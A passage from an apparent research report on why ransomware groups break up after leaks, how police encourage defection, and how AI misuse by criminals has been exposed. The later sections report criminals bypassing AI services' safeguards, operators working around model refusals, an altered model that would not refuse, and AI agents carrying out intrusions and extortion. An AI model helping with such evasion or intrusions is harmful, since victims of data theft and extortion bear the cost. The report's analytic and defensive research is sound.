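Earlier decline fits these outcomes better than other explanations do. Conti in 2022 and Black Basta were in serious trouble before their leaks and ended afterward, while Conti in 2021 and The Gentlemen were growing and continued. LockBit is the exception, because it was weak and survived anyway. Yanluowang could support or contradict this pattern, since nobody knows what its members were doing in October 2022. Conti's two leaks allow a comparison within one group, but the 2022 leak revealed far more than the 2021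 manual did, so the group's worse condition was not the only difference.

Loss of payments is the best explanation for Conti's end, but this explanation is hard to test in the other cases because outsiders seldom see a group's income. Some of The Gentlemen's victims must be paying, because the group has kept up its attacks for more than six months and its affiliates, who live on their share of ransoms, could move to Qilin at any time. The group's rising victim count does not prove this by itself, since Conti was also busy just after its leak.

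How a group pays its people may matter as much to its survival as how much money comes in. Conti owed its staff wages whether or not any victim paid. The Gentlemen mostly pays its people a share of what they bring in, so a bad month costs it much less. This could explain why the same kind of leak would be more dangerous to a group run like a company than to a loosely organized service. But paying shares does not guarantee survival, since Black Basta also relied heavily on them and failed.

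There is hardly any evidence that internal political splits break up groups. Conti is the only one of the five with a documented quarrel about politics, and few members joined in. The quarrels in Black Basta's chats were mostly about money. A serious split over a war might well destroy a group, particularly if half its attackers left at once, but none of these cases shows that happening.

Leaders with a replaceable brand can drop it as soon as it scares off victims or attracts the police, so the name is less likely to survive but the people are more likely to stay in business. Conti's leaders could give up the name because their teams could work under other names. LockBit kept its famous name, but many of its affiliates stayed with competitors. Counting surviving names would therefore make LockBit look stronger than it was and Conti's people look weaker than they were.

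The leaker's motive does not explain which groups survived either. The only leak by a known defector, m1Geelka, did Conti no lasting harm. Of the three groups that ended, an infiltrator exposed Conti and unidentified people exposed the other two. None of these cases shows a group breaking up because a member leaked its secrets for a cause.

### How far six cases can be trusted

Three of the six exposures ended in the group's breakup, a rate of 50%, but with so few cases a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. Even that interval assumes the six are a fair and independent sample, which they are not, since two involve Conti.

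With only six cases, patterns can also easily appear by chance. If an irrelevant feature were present in three of the groups, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were exactly the three that ended. With four such independent features, the chance that at least one matched perfectly would be about 19%. Earlier decline does not match perfectly, and its main support is that it makes sense and fits what is known in detail about Conti and Black Basta.

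Ransomware brands also often disappear without a leak. Check Point counted 91 active brands in the second quarter of 2026 and 117 in the third. Of those 117, 51 had not posted victims in the second quarter, so 66 of the original 91 were still naming victims and 25, or 27%, were not. If the same share dropped out every quarter and none returned, about 47% would be gone within six months, which is close to the 50% of exposed groups that ended.

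The comparison makes leaks look less harmful than they may be, because most brands are small and Conti and Black Basta were large. Orova, for example, appeared in July 2026 and listed 35 victims in August but only two in September. A group that size can disappear when a few people change jobs. Some quiet brands also come back, since nine of the 51 had posted victims before. A proper test would compare exposed groups with unexposed ones of similar size, age and recent activity, but there do not seem to be enough well-documented leaks for that yet.

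Publicity makes the sample less representative still. Journalists and security companies have more reason to study a leak from a famous group, and are more likely to retell it if the group then collapses. Even Black Basta's chats were online for nine days before many people noticed. Leaks from small groups may never attract attention, whether or not they do any damage. The table could also be biased in the other direction, because it would omit a group that broke up after a member quietly talked to the police.

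Name changes affect the results most. SOCRadar writes that Black Basta "reshuffled and carried on", which may be a fair description of its members, but the group itself stopped. Tracking people therefore turns up many more survivors than tracking organisations.

Black Basta may have rebranded as The Gentlemen instead of breaking up. Shared members are plausible, but the public evidence does not establish that Black Basta's team survived under this name. If largely the same people ran both, the group became more successful than before. Ransom-ISAC judges with moderate to high confidence that The Gentlemen descends from Black Basta, partly because The Gentlemen's members shared screenshots from a chat server that Cloudflare attributes to Black Basta. But KELA found that these members were studying Black Basta's leaked chats to learn its methods, so they could have obtained at least some of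 this material without having worked there. The Gentlemen's founder is also known to have worked with Qilin and several other services.

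## How police and courts encourage defection

Police can make each member of a group afraid that a colleague will talk first, though they cannot start a war or a political quarrel inside it. They offer cash for names and shorter sentences for testimony, and after seizing a group's servers they sometimes write to its members. They do this to raise p, each member's chance of defecting. Members who accept a deal defect, but they seldom cause an insider leak, because they give the records to investigators rather than the public.

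### Why it pays to talk first

Suppose police arrest two members of a group, A and B, who each face ten years in prison. If both stay silent, each has a 20% chance of being convicted on the evidence, or an average of two years in prison. The first to testify gets one year, and the other is certain to get ten. If both decide to talk, each has an even chance of being first, or an average of 5.5 years. The table gives each member's expected years in prison.

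| | B stays silent | B talks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 2, B 2 | A 10, B 1 |
| **A talks** | A 1, B 10 | A 5.5, B 5.5 |

A gets a shorter sentence by talking, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both talk and get 5.5 years each, although they would have faced only two years each if both had kept quiet. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In practice, people who talk can also lose friends and fear revenge. Suppose that for A this is as bad as three more years in prison. If B stays silent, talking is then as bad for A as four years in prison, which is worse than the two years for silence. If B talks, it is as bad as 8.5 years, which is still better than ten. A should now talk only if the chance of B talking is above 4/7, or about 57%. Police can therefore win A over just by changing what A believes about B, without new evidence or a better offer.

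A hint that B is already cooperating can also backfire. If police have only one deal to give and B has taken it, A gains nothing by talking. Police who announce that a leader has talked need to reserve something to offer people who come forward later.

### Rewards and reduced sentences

In May 2022 the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information identifying or locating Conti's leaders, and up to $5 million more for information leading to the arrest or conviction of anyone involved in a Conti attack. The larger sum was more than 460 years' pay at Conti's average wage of about $1,800 a month. But most employees knew their managers only by alias, and Conti was already closing, so the offer cannot explain its breakup. Outsiders could also claim the money, and one of them, GangExposed, said he had passed it up.

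A shorter prison sentence is worth most to a hacker the police have already caught. The FBI confronted Hector Monsegur, who led the hacking group LulzSec under the name Sabu, in June 2011, and he agreed to cooperate almost at once. For months he kept chatting with other hackers while agents watched, and he helped the FBI identify several of them. His recommended sentence under American guidelines was at least 21 years, but in 2014 a judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already served.

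### Operation Cronos and LockBit

Operation Cronos, an international police campaign against LockBit, used most of these methods at once. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* dates the first outages to 19 February 2024. Britain's National Crime Agency had infiltrated LockBit's systems and taken over its leak site and the panel affiliates used to build attacks. The agency also had information on 194 affiliates. Affiliates who logged in found a message addressed to them by username, warning that police had their chats and details of their victims.

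Police then used the leak site to run a countdown to a revelation about LockBitSupp, the group's leader. When it ended, they did not name him, but wrote that they knew who he was and that he had "engaged with law enforcement". The claim that he had engaged may have been partly true. In May, American prosecutors named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and alleged that he had contacted law enforcement after the seizure and offered his services in exchange for the names of his competitors. Affiliates could not know whether he had offered anything else.

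The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published in May 2024, gave affiliates more reasons to distrust LockBit's leader. In December 2022 he had apologised for an attack on a children's hospital and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible. The seized records showed that this affiliate had stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join but seem never to have received a ransom. Victims learned that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment and that its decryption tools sometimes failed.

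The agency reported that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK were down by 73%. The drop in affiliates probably exaggerates the loss. The 194 seem to include everyone in the records up to February, while the 69 were active in the three months after it, and a shorter period would produce a lower count anyway. The fall in attacks is more convincing, though the figure comes from the agency that ran the operation and covers only the UK.

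Chainalysis estimated that LockBit's income also fell, by about 79% between the first and second halves of 2024. Total ransomware payments were about 35% lower in 2024 than in 2023, so LockBit appears to have done much worse than its competitors, though the two figures cover different periods.

None of these figures is a count of defectors. A researcher at Secureworks told Computer Weekly that affiliates had scattered to other services or begun working alone. Distrust of LockBitSupp gave them a reason to leave, but they could leave without helping the police. In October 2024 police announced four more arrests, according to Albanian Daily News' *LockBit Power Cut*, but there is no public evidence that an informant led to them. Cronos did much more measurable damage to LockBit than the 2025 breach, but it both spread distrust and took away the group's servers, so the effect of the messages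 alone is unknown.

### The appeals of Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame appealed to criminals more openly. When police began seizing malware networks in May 2024, they also launched a website with a countdown clock and short videos, some in Russian, about people they were looking for. The site invited criminals to get in touch and told them they would not be the first or the last to do so. This was an attempt to make each member of a group think the others were more likely to talk.

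The clearest result came from a seized customer list. In April 2025 Europol said police had used a database from Smokeloader, a service that installed malware on victims' computers for paying customers, to find and question some of those customers. Several agreed to let investigators examine their devices. Police had approached them first, so their cooperation doesn't show that the videos worked. There seems to be no public count of people who came forward on their own, and no public estimate of how many attacks the appeals prevented.

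### ShinyHunters in autumn 2026

ShinyHunters was easier for Western police to reach because most of its members are, experts believe, young English speakers. On 15 September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old from Amsterdam on suspicion of playing a role in the group (Corder, 2026, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*). He was Pepijn van der Stap, who had an earlier conviction for hacking. A source told Krebs that officers arrested him while he was using Signal, an encrypted messenger, and could therefore read his recent conversations (Krebs, 2026, *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site*).

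Rey, the teenager from Jordan, then took over the ShinyHunters name and boasted of stealing data from the FBI's recruitment website and of extorting Clop. In *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests*, Krebs (2026) reports that Rey's posts included pictures of Umbreon, a Pokémon whose name van der Stap had once used as an alias. Krebs saw this as an apparent attempt to frame van der Stap for both hacks. If so, an arrest had set one member against another before the FBI made any public offer. Members of Storm-2139, a group that misused AI services, similarly blamed one another after Microsoft sued.

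On 29 September Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's Cyber Division, told the remaining members of ShinyHunters in a video, "I suggest you reach out first while the choice is still yours," as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FBI warns ShinyHunters members to come forward after alleged leader’s arrest*. He added that other groups had been wrong to think their friends would protect them. ShinyHunters was defiant at first, calling the FBI hack a marketing campaign and saying it had never meant to publish the data, according to Arghire (2026) in *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*.

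Four days after the video, Reuters reported that Jordanian authorities had detained Rey and that he was cooperating with the FBI. *Exclusive-ShinyHunters hacker in FBI data theft detained in Jordan, cooperating with bureau* (Winter, Satter and Vicens, 2026) relies on three unnamed sources, one of whom said that Rey was taking investigators through his devices and messages to help them find the others. Jordan confirmed the arrest the next day, according to The National's *Jordan says suspected ShinyHunters hacker arrested after FBI data theft claim* (2026), but the evidence that he is cooperating still comes from the unnamed sources.

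Two of those sources said the detention began on 29 September, the day of the FBI's appeal. If they are right, Rey probably did not come forward in response to the appeal and started cooperating only in custody. He had told Krebs in November 2025 that he had given up extortion and was already helping the police, yet ShinyHunters kept attacking companies and he later took charge of it. Either he was lying in 2025 or his help did little to stop the group. The 2026 account is more credible because it does not come from Rey. But if the sources were officials, they had a reason to publicise it, because it would alarm anyone who had messaged him.

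The group's Tor site disappeared on 30 September. Its operators blamed sabotage by rivals and an unrelated incident, then told Reuters that they wanted "no further escalation" with the FBI. A second extortion site, Shinywire, stayed up until 16 October, so Rey's detention did not immediately shut everything down.

On 9 October Krebs reported that the FBI had arrested Edward Dubrovsky, a Canadian ransom negotiator. Prosecutors have charged him with extortion and threatening to disclose stolen data. A source told Krebs that van der Stap's Signal messages included frequent conversations with Dubrovsky. Van der Stap's open Signal account may therefore have contributed more to the arrest than Rey's cooperation did.

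It is too early to say that ShinyHunters has broken up, because the name has stayed in use after arrests before. French hackers ran the group when it appeared in 2019, and as police arrested them one by one, control eventually passed to Rey.

### Evidence from Mafia witnesses

The best evidence on whether deals work comes from Italy, where a 1991 law offered shorter sentences to members of the Mafia and similar groups who testified against their own group. In *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (2013), Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues modeled such deals and compared the model with Italian crime data.

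In the model, a boss hires a member to commit a crime. If the police investigate, the member testifies when

θ > (1 − a − c)S + L

Here S is the member's sentence, a is the share of it that a deal removes, c is the chance of conviction if he stays silent, L is the harm he expects from revenge, and θ is how much he dreads standing trial. For a ten-year sentence, a 90% reduction, a 20% chance of conviction and revenge as bad as three years in prison, the right-hand side is two years, so he talks if he dreads the trial more than two years in prison.

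In this model, leniency makes crime cheaper for the boss, because a member who can expect a lighter punishment will work for less. Acconcia and colleagues found that some leniency still reduces crime, because it makes the boss's conviction more likely. In a version with two members, each is also more willing to talk because he fears the other will.

Insider testimony had already proved valuable before the law was passed. In a trial of 114 suspected mafiosi in the late 1960s, the court convicted only ten, and in 1969 another court acquitted all 64 defendants. In the Palermo "Maxi Trial", which ended in 1987, Tommaso Buscetta and another former member testified, and the court convicted 360 of the 474 defendants.

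Acconcia and colleagues measured the law's effect on crime using murders, which seldom go unrecorded. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, then fell to 119 by 2007. Robberies of banks and post offices did not fall in the same way. The pattern in murders appeared in four separate provinces, so the end of a single gang war is unlikely to explain it.

But other murders fell too. Mafia murders equalled about 50% of all other intentional murders in 1991 and about 20% in 2007, so the others fell from roughly 1,400 to 600. If Mafia murders had fallen at the same rate, there would still have been about 300 in 2007. The law may explain some of the difference between 300 and 119, but Italy also introduced harsher sentences and a witness protection programme in 1991, and sent troops to Sicily after the Mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992.

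Prosecutions also rose. In the four regions with the strongest Mafia presence, the ratio of Mafia prosecutions to cases the police reported grew about four times as fast as the same ratio for ordinary criminal associations. These provincial figures begin in 1993, so they cannot show whether the trend started with the law.

The result most relevant to hackers is that, in the ten worst-affected judicial districts, a rise of ten percentage points in the acquittal rate was associated with about one fewer informant a year. People seem to talk when they expect a conviction. This is consistent with the history of the Mafia, whose members rarely came forward before they were under investigation.

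Acconcia and colleagues also argue that family ties kept members of the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta loyal, citing the fact that it produced only 101 of the 833 informants in the protection programme in 2008. Blood ties may discourage defection, but these numbers are poor evidence for it. The 'Ndrangheta produced 12% of the informants, while Calabria accounted for only 10% of Mafia convictions between 1982 and 2001. The 'Ndrangheta also had more informants per person prosecuted than the Sicilian Mafia or the Neapolitan Camorra, according to the study's own figures.

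### How a deal differs from a cause

Deals work best on people who are afraid of prison, especially those already under arrest. Someone unknown to the police and beyond the reach of Western courts can still leak for a cause, as the source of the Vulkan files apparently did. Deals may also be less effective with teenagers like Rey, who can usually expect lighter sentences than adults and so have less to gain from a reduction.

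Someone who talks to police in return for a shorter sentence has a reason to exaggerate other people's guilt and play down their own. Rey apparently tried to frame van der Stap, which is a reason to treat his account with caution. Investigators can check much of what he tells them against his devices, and a defendant can challenge it in court. An ideological leaker has less reason to please prosecutors but may still choose or alter files to hurt an enemy. Outsiders can check a published archive, as Gray and colleagues did with Conti's, but not statements made privately to the FBI.

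The state can protect a cooperating witness, while a leaker usually must rely on anonymity. Buscetta received a new identity in the United States, and Italy has given its witnesses housing and a regular income. Hackers who know one another only by alias may be in less danger than mafiosi, but Rey's real name was public before he was detained, and his cooperation was reported within days. Dutch police suspect van der Stap of trying to arrange two murders. They say this is unrelated to the ShinyHunters case, so it is not evidence that the group punished informants, but the allegation could still frighten a member who was thinking of talking.

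Offers are least effective in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. If A, the member in the payoff table, lived there and had a 5% chance of facing a Western court, a deal would save him at most 5% of nine years, or about five months, far less than the three years' worth of harm he expects from talking. A 2022 Russian law could also send him to prison for up to eight years for secretly cooperating with a foreign state against Russia's security.

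Cash could tempt even a Russian hacker who faces little risk of arrest, but he would probably have to leave Russia to enjoy it safely. Travel also makes members easier to arrest; Nefedov, for example, was arrested in Armenia. A Russian hacker who wants to holiday abroad or move his family therefore has more reason to consider a deal than one who is content to stay at home.

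## How groups misusing AI have been exposed so far

A lawsuit can turn members of a group against one another much as an arrest can. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people connected with Storm-2139, its name for a network that sold access to AI services through stolen customer accounts. Within weeks, suspected members were sending Microsoft's lawyers information about one another. Several other criminals have since revealed to researchers how they use AI by leaving their own servers open to anyone.

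### Storm-2139 and Microsoft's lawsuit

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Storm-2139 consisted of creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and supplied access, often at several prices, and users who made the images. Members collected customers' publicly exposed credentials, used them to get into services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and bypassed the services' safeguards. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented. The group produced "thousands of harmful images", according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

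The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on, and the case was unsealed in January 2025. People in channels that Microsoft was watching began guessing who the ten defendants were. One post claimed that a provider called Fiz had revealed a first name on two sites for programmers, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Some people published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

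The lawyers also received emails, including several from suspected members who blamed others. One, dated 11 January 2025, said that a man called Drago was using and selling Azure access and that all his information was public. Another described a proxy server that passed requests from more than 3,500 users to an AI service. The sender named several people and offered more information.

On 27 February Microsoft identified four defendants, including Drago and Asakuri, who both appear in the emails. Microsoft attributes the identifications to "investigation and discovery" and does not say whether the emails helped. The emails may have added little, since Microsoft was already reading the network's channels. Microsoft also dropped its claims against a defendant in Illinois. It says it did so to avoid complicating possible criminal proceedings, so the dismissal is not evidence that the defendant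 made a deal.

Legal pressure best explains the emails. They came soon after the seizure and the unsealing, when anyone in the network could fear being one of the ten unnamed defendants, and blaming someone else was an easy way to look less important. But the senders may not all have been members. The email about the proxy said that its operators stole keys and lied about donations, a complaint that could equally have come from a cheated customer or a rival.

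The published emails show no political or moral motive. Accusing someone of theft is a kind of moral complaint, but a person trying to avoid a lawsuit would do the same. Almost all the public evidence also comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in presenting its lawsuit as effective. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* describes the same quarrels but relies on Microsoft's account.

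The senders gave their information privately and did not publish the network's records, so this was not an insider leak. It is unclear whether the network broke up. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the network's service, but the complaint describes several people running their own versions of the proxy, with some of the code on public websites. Others could have started again with the same tools.

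A service like this has many potential informants because it has many customers. If each of 3,500 users had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would report it. But an ordinary user would know little beyond the service's address and a few aliases.

### What The Gentlemen's chats show about AI

The Gentlemen is mainly a ransomware group. Its leaked chats, which probably came out through its hosting company, show members using AI for supporting work. The administrator, zeta88, said he had built the affiliates' panel in three days with AI-assisted coding. He warned that a person still had to understand the code well enough to correct it, according to Check Point Research. He also told affiliates to look up technical details with an AI instead of asking in the group's channel.

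Ransom-ISAC quotes zeta88 recommending GPT and Claude for writing to victims, which would help Russian speakers negotiate in English. Ransom-ISAC calls this established practice, but a single casual remark is weak evidence of how often anyone did it. The evidence that ChatGPT made the group's logo is stronger, because the image file's metadata lists it as the source.

The group seems to have discussed other ideas without acting on them. A member called qbit shared a version of the Chinese model Qwen that someone had altered so it would not refuse requests. Protagor suggested renting computing power to run such a model on stolen files, which KELA reports would have amounted to hundreds of gigabytes. He admitted that he did not know how to do this, and Check Point found no sign that the group had done so. Wick, another affiliate, complained that the AI's advice was useless.

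Ransom-ISAC's copy contains 3,366 messages from nine accounts, and the published quotations about AI come from four of them. More accounts may have discussed AI, because the copy is incomplete and researchers quote only a selection. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD* (the security company's name for the group) more cautiously says that affiliates may have used AI, particularly DeepSeek, but that it is unclear exactly how. That caution seems right for the affiliates, but zeta88 described his own use plainly.

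Ransom-ISAC found no evidence in the chats that AI had written malware or carried out any part of a break-in. But the chats may understate the group's use of AI, because an affiliate who gets help from an AI has less need to ask a colleague. If affiliates followed zeta88's advice, their questions would be in their own AI logs instead of on the chat server. Less than six months after the last leaked message, researchers found such logs on servers linked to affiliates of The Gentlemen.

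### AI logs on open servers

SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (20 October 2026) describes a system for AI-driven attacks run by affiliates of The Gentlemen and of INC, another ransomware service. SOCRadar had found seven exposed servers. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) lists AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption software among their contents.

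The 8,257 messages came from 133 sessions, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). All were in one exposed directory, so the seven servers together may have held more. That directory alone contained about two and a half times as many messages as Ransom-ISAC's copy of The Gentlemen's chats.

These messages were between an operator and an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, whereas most messages in a group's chat are between people. The operator wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, and the agent carried out the intrusion. Other files tracked victims, stolen credentials and progress. The records also show that models refused requests, the operator tried to get round the refusals, and attacks had mixed results against security software.

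An operator has reason to keep such records, because a new session with an AI agent normally starts with no memory of the last one and someone has to supply the details again. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes how an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware service kept a folder for each target, with files for the task, the known facts and the progress so far. Handover notes in Russian, with instructions to paste them into a new session, listed the access already gained and the rules the agent had to follow, such as not testing stolen credentials without permission.

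Conti needed its chat logs to manage and pay people, and this affiliate needed notes so that an agent could resume work. Deleting these records would have slowed the attacks. The notes were also written to bring a newcomer up to date, so an outsider who copied one could understand an attack without reading thousands of messages in a chat archive.

The next table compares five exposures that researchers reported in 2026. The Bissa scanner was an operation that stole credentials in bulk, and Azazel is the affiliate who cheated The Gentlemen.

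| Reported | Whose server | Evidence of AI use | Apparent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Operator of the Bissa scanner | Use of an AI coding assistant | More than 900 successful exploits |
| August | An affiliate of Aurora, a ransomware group | Chats planning attacks | More than 20 organisations |
| October | Azazel | Attacks run through an AI assistant | More than two dozen organisations |
| October | Affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen | 8,257 messages with an agent | About 62 organisations targeted |
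| November | An affiliate of Rhysida | Handover notes and progress files | Victims in at least four countries |

Researchers learned of all five from exposed servers, and no defector is known to have helped find any of them. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) also describes Telegram alerts that revealed the operator's public aliases. The Bissa server held more than 13,000 files, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*. In a further case, CloudSEK, a security company, found an operator's entire home directory exposed. It included transcripts of sessions with multiple AI agents that took orders over Telegram and carried out whole intrusions unattended.

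### What the logs can and cannot replace

The Aurora case shows how much researchers can learn without a defector. CloudSEK (2026) found a directory covering April to July that contained the affiliate's AI chats and a history of typed commands. CloudSEK's researchers also used a key recovered from the ransomware to read a finished negotiation. Working with TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, they followed the payment and found that the affiliate's wallet held 7 bitcoin, probably from several victims.

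The payments that CloudSEK examined had no fixed split between affiliate and operator, and the smaller share ranged from 21% to 46%. Human sources separately told CloudSEK that the two sides negotiated the affiliate's share for each victim. Without those sources, the payment records could have suggested several other explanations, such as an extra partner in some attacks.

Logs can also help identify who was responsible. On 25 November Hunt.io, another research company, concluded that a Chinese-speaking crew was using a toolkit written by Russian speakers. CloudSEK found overlapping servers and argued that the user was a Russian-speaking affiliate of Rhysida, because the handover notes were in Russian. CloudSEK's argument is stronger, since anyone can use a tool written in Russian but few people write private working notes in a language they don't speak. The same affiliate had tried to log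 in to a Brazilian state court's network in early October. Rhysida named the court as a victim in November, and the court confirmed that files had leaked.

Agent logs have a clear advantage over chats as evidence. Gang members may exaggerate to impress one another, as those of Silent Ransom Group may have done, but an operator gains nothing by lying to an agent about which passwords work. Agents may still mistakenly record a failed attack as a success, so investigators need to check the logs against victims' systems or other records.

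The AI logs are much less useful for exposing a whole group. Conti's chats covered hundreds of people, their pay and their quarrels, while an AI log may record one person's attacks in great detail but contain almost nothing about colleagues. The INC and Gentlemen servers are a partial exception, because the person behind them also provided infrastructure to other criminals.

That difference should make AI logs less likely than chats to break up a group. An affiliate whose server is exposed can lose tools, targets and perhaps anonymity, while the rest of the service keeps running. The Gentlemen was still active in mid-November, and at the end of the month IntelFusions was reporting on INC's attacks on Indian companies. It is too early to apply the six-month test, but neither service stopped soon after SOCRadar's report.

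An open server can create distrust in a group much as a defector would. Azazel's server gave The Gentlemen evidence that he had cheated them, without any member having to report him.

The same openness is dangerous for victims. IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026) reports that Azazel's servers held about 6 terabytes of stolen data and that CloudSEK watched one theft in progress. Other criminals could have found the files too. CloudSEK warned the affected organisations before publishing, and delayed its Aurora report until 27 August to give itself time to do so. Warning victims first is better for them than releasing an entire archive, as happened with Silent Ransom Group, but it depends on a responsible researcher finding the server before criminals do.

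Members of The Gentlemen who wanted to run AI models on their own or rented machines could have kept their prompts from AI companies, which can detect some misuse. They would still have had to protect any copies they saved. Careful operators may already do this. Researchers can only find servers left exposed, so the known cases probably overstate how careless criminals are with saved prompts.

### Whether anyone has leaked for a cause

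None of these exposures is known to have involved an insider acting for a political or moral cause, but this is very weak evidence about how often such insiders come forward. Only Storm-2139 had AI misuse as its main business. The Gentlemen's chats probably came from a hosting breach, and the remaining cases came to light through servers that careless operators had left open, not through defectors. These cases therefore show almost nothing about people who work for sellers of criminal chatbots or deepfake services.

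Even if members of such services were as likely to leak as Conti's, leaks would be rare. At the crude rate estimated from Conti, 0.6% per member per year, a service with ten members would have about a 6% chance of a leak in a year. Across ten services of that size, the chance of no leak in a year would be 55%. Leaks motivated by a cause would be rarer still, since the only leak the estimate is based on was about pay.

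A leak from a small deepfake service could also go unnoticed, and journalists might decline to publish its files because the files could contain the images that harmed the victims.

People who help run a deepfake service know what it is for, so anyone with strong objections would probably not have joined. The customers are more mixed. Microsoft's complaint describes seven users of Storm-2139, three of whom did not appear to have made images that broke the company's rules. Such a customer might be shocked to learn what others were doing, but would have few internal records to publish.

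Someone who objected could report the service to the company whose AI it was abusing. If one of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers came from such a person, outsiders could not easily tell it from an email by a member trying to avoid being sued.

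## Whether AI leaves fewer people who could defect

The main reason to think AI could make leaks by members rarer is that it could let criminal hacking groups operate with fewer people. Groups need members to write malware, break into networks and negotiate with victims. If AI can do that work, groups can be smaller, and smaller groups should leak less often because fewer members know their secrets. A criminal who works alone has no colleagues to betray him. However, leaks can also come from outsiders, AI may not replace the members who know the most, and a group whose members become more productive may keep them all.

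### From 100 members to three

If each member has a 2% chance of leaking per year, as assumed, cutting a group from 100 people to three lowers its yearly risk of a leak from 87% to 6%. At the rate estimated from Conti's history, the risk falls from 45% to just under 2%. Each of the three would need a 49% yearly chance of leaking to bring the group's risk back to 87%. A lone operator has no fellow members to betray him, so the 2% that the formula gives for him is only the chance that he exposes himself.

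The drop is much smaller for the most damaging leaks. If only five of the 100 members could copy the whole chat server, the chance that the entire archive would leak was about 10% a year. In a crew of three, everyone probably knows nearly everything, so almost any leak would be complete. Shrinking the group therefore lowers the annual risk of a complete leak only from about 10% to 6%.

The effect also depends on what the other 97 people do. If they give up crime, they have nothing left to leak. If AI helps them form their own crews of three, there is still about an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 or so people leaks in a given year, but each leak exposes only three of them. If they all work alone, there are no members left to defect.

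Members rarely leaked even when groups were large, and small groups can still leak in other ways. A crew of three still rents servers and can leave one unsecured. An infiltrator would find it harder to join such a crew, though, because the crew doesn't need to advertise for staff. The police may lose more information than the public does, since they rely on members who talk to them privately, as Hector Monsegur of LulzSec did.

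### What lone operators have done

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, to steal data and extort the owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, helped with the break-ins, disguised malware and sorted the stolen files. It also used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

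At Conti, about 100 employees and the group's affiliates shared that work, and its leak site listed an average of 43 victims a month in 2021. That figure leaves out victims who paid, and Anthropic's figure of 17 may include organisations that lost little, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, 17 is a lot for one person. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, made a narrower claim in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have taken a team of such actors.

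The operator may still have had help. Anthropic can see what happens in Claude accounts, but someone who sold access or laundered money might not appear there. Its simulated example of the operator's instructions mentions "supplied access details", which could mean somebody else provided them. Anthropic also gives no figure for ransoms paid, so the case shows that one person could make the threats, but not that they could also collect the money.

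Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. They took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign platform alone, and built a doxxing site where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

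That case suggests a second way AI could affect ideological leaks. Someone with strong convictions but limited skills once had to join others to run a campaign of this size, and might later have fallen out with them over politics. If AI lets that person run the campaign alone, there are no partners who could leak after a political dispute.

Other criminals have automated much of their work without leaving their groups. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters using Claude. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this. But the members still had conversations with one another that could expose them, such as those on Pepijn van der Stap's Signal account.

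AI can also increase what a team can do without reducing its size. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations while thirteen AI agents collected documents on a schedule. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people OpenAI banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. One example was an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. If AI raises a scam's profit per worker, its managers have a reason to hire more people.

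### How common lone operators are

These cases cannot show how many criminals now work alone. Anthropic calls them notable and novel rather than typical. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on the misuse it detects.

A larger sample suggests that most misuse falls well short of replacing a team. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. But the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection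 may explain part of the rise.

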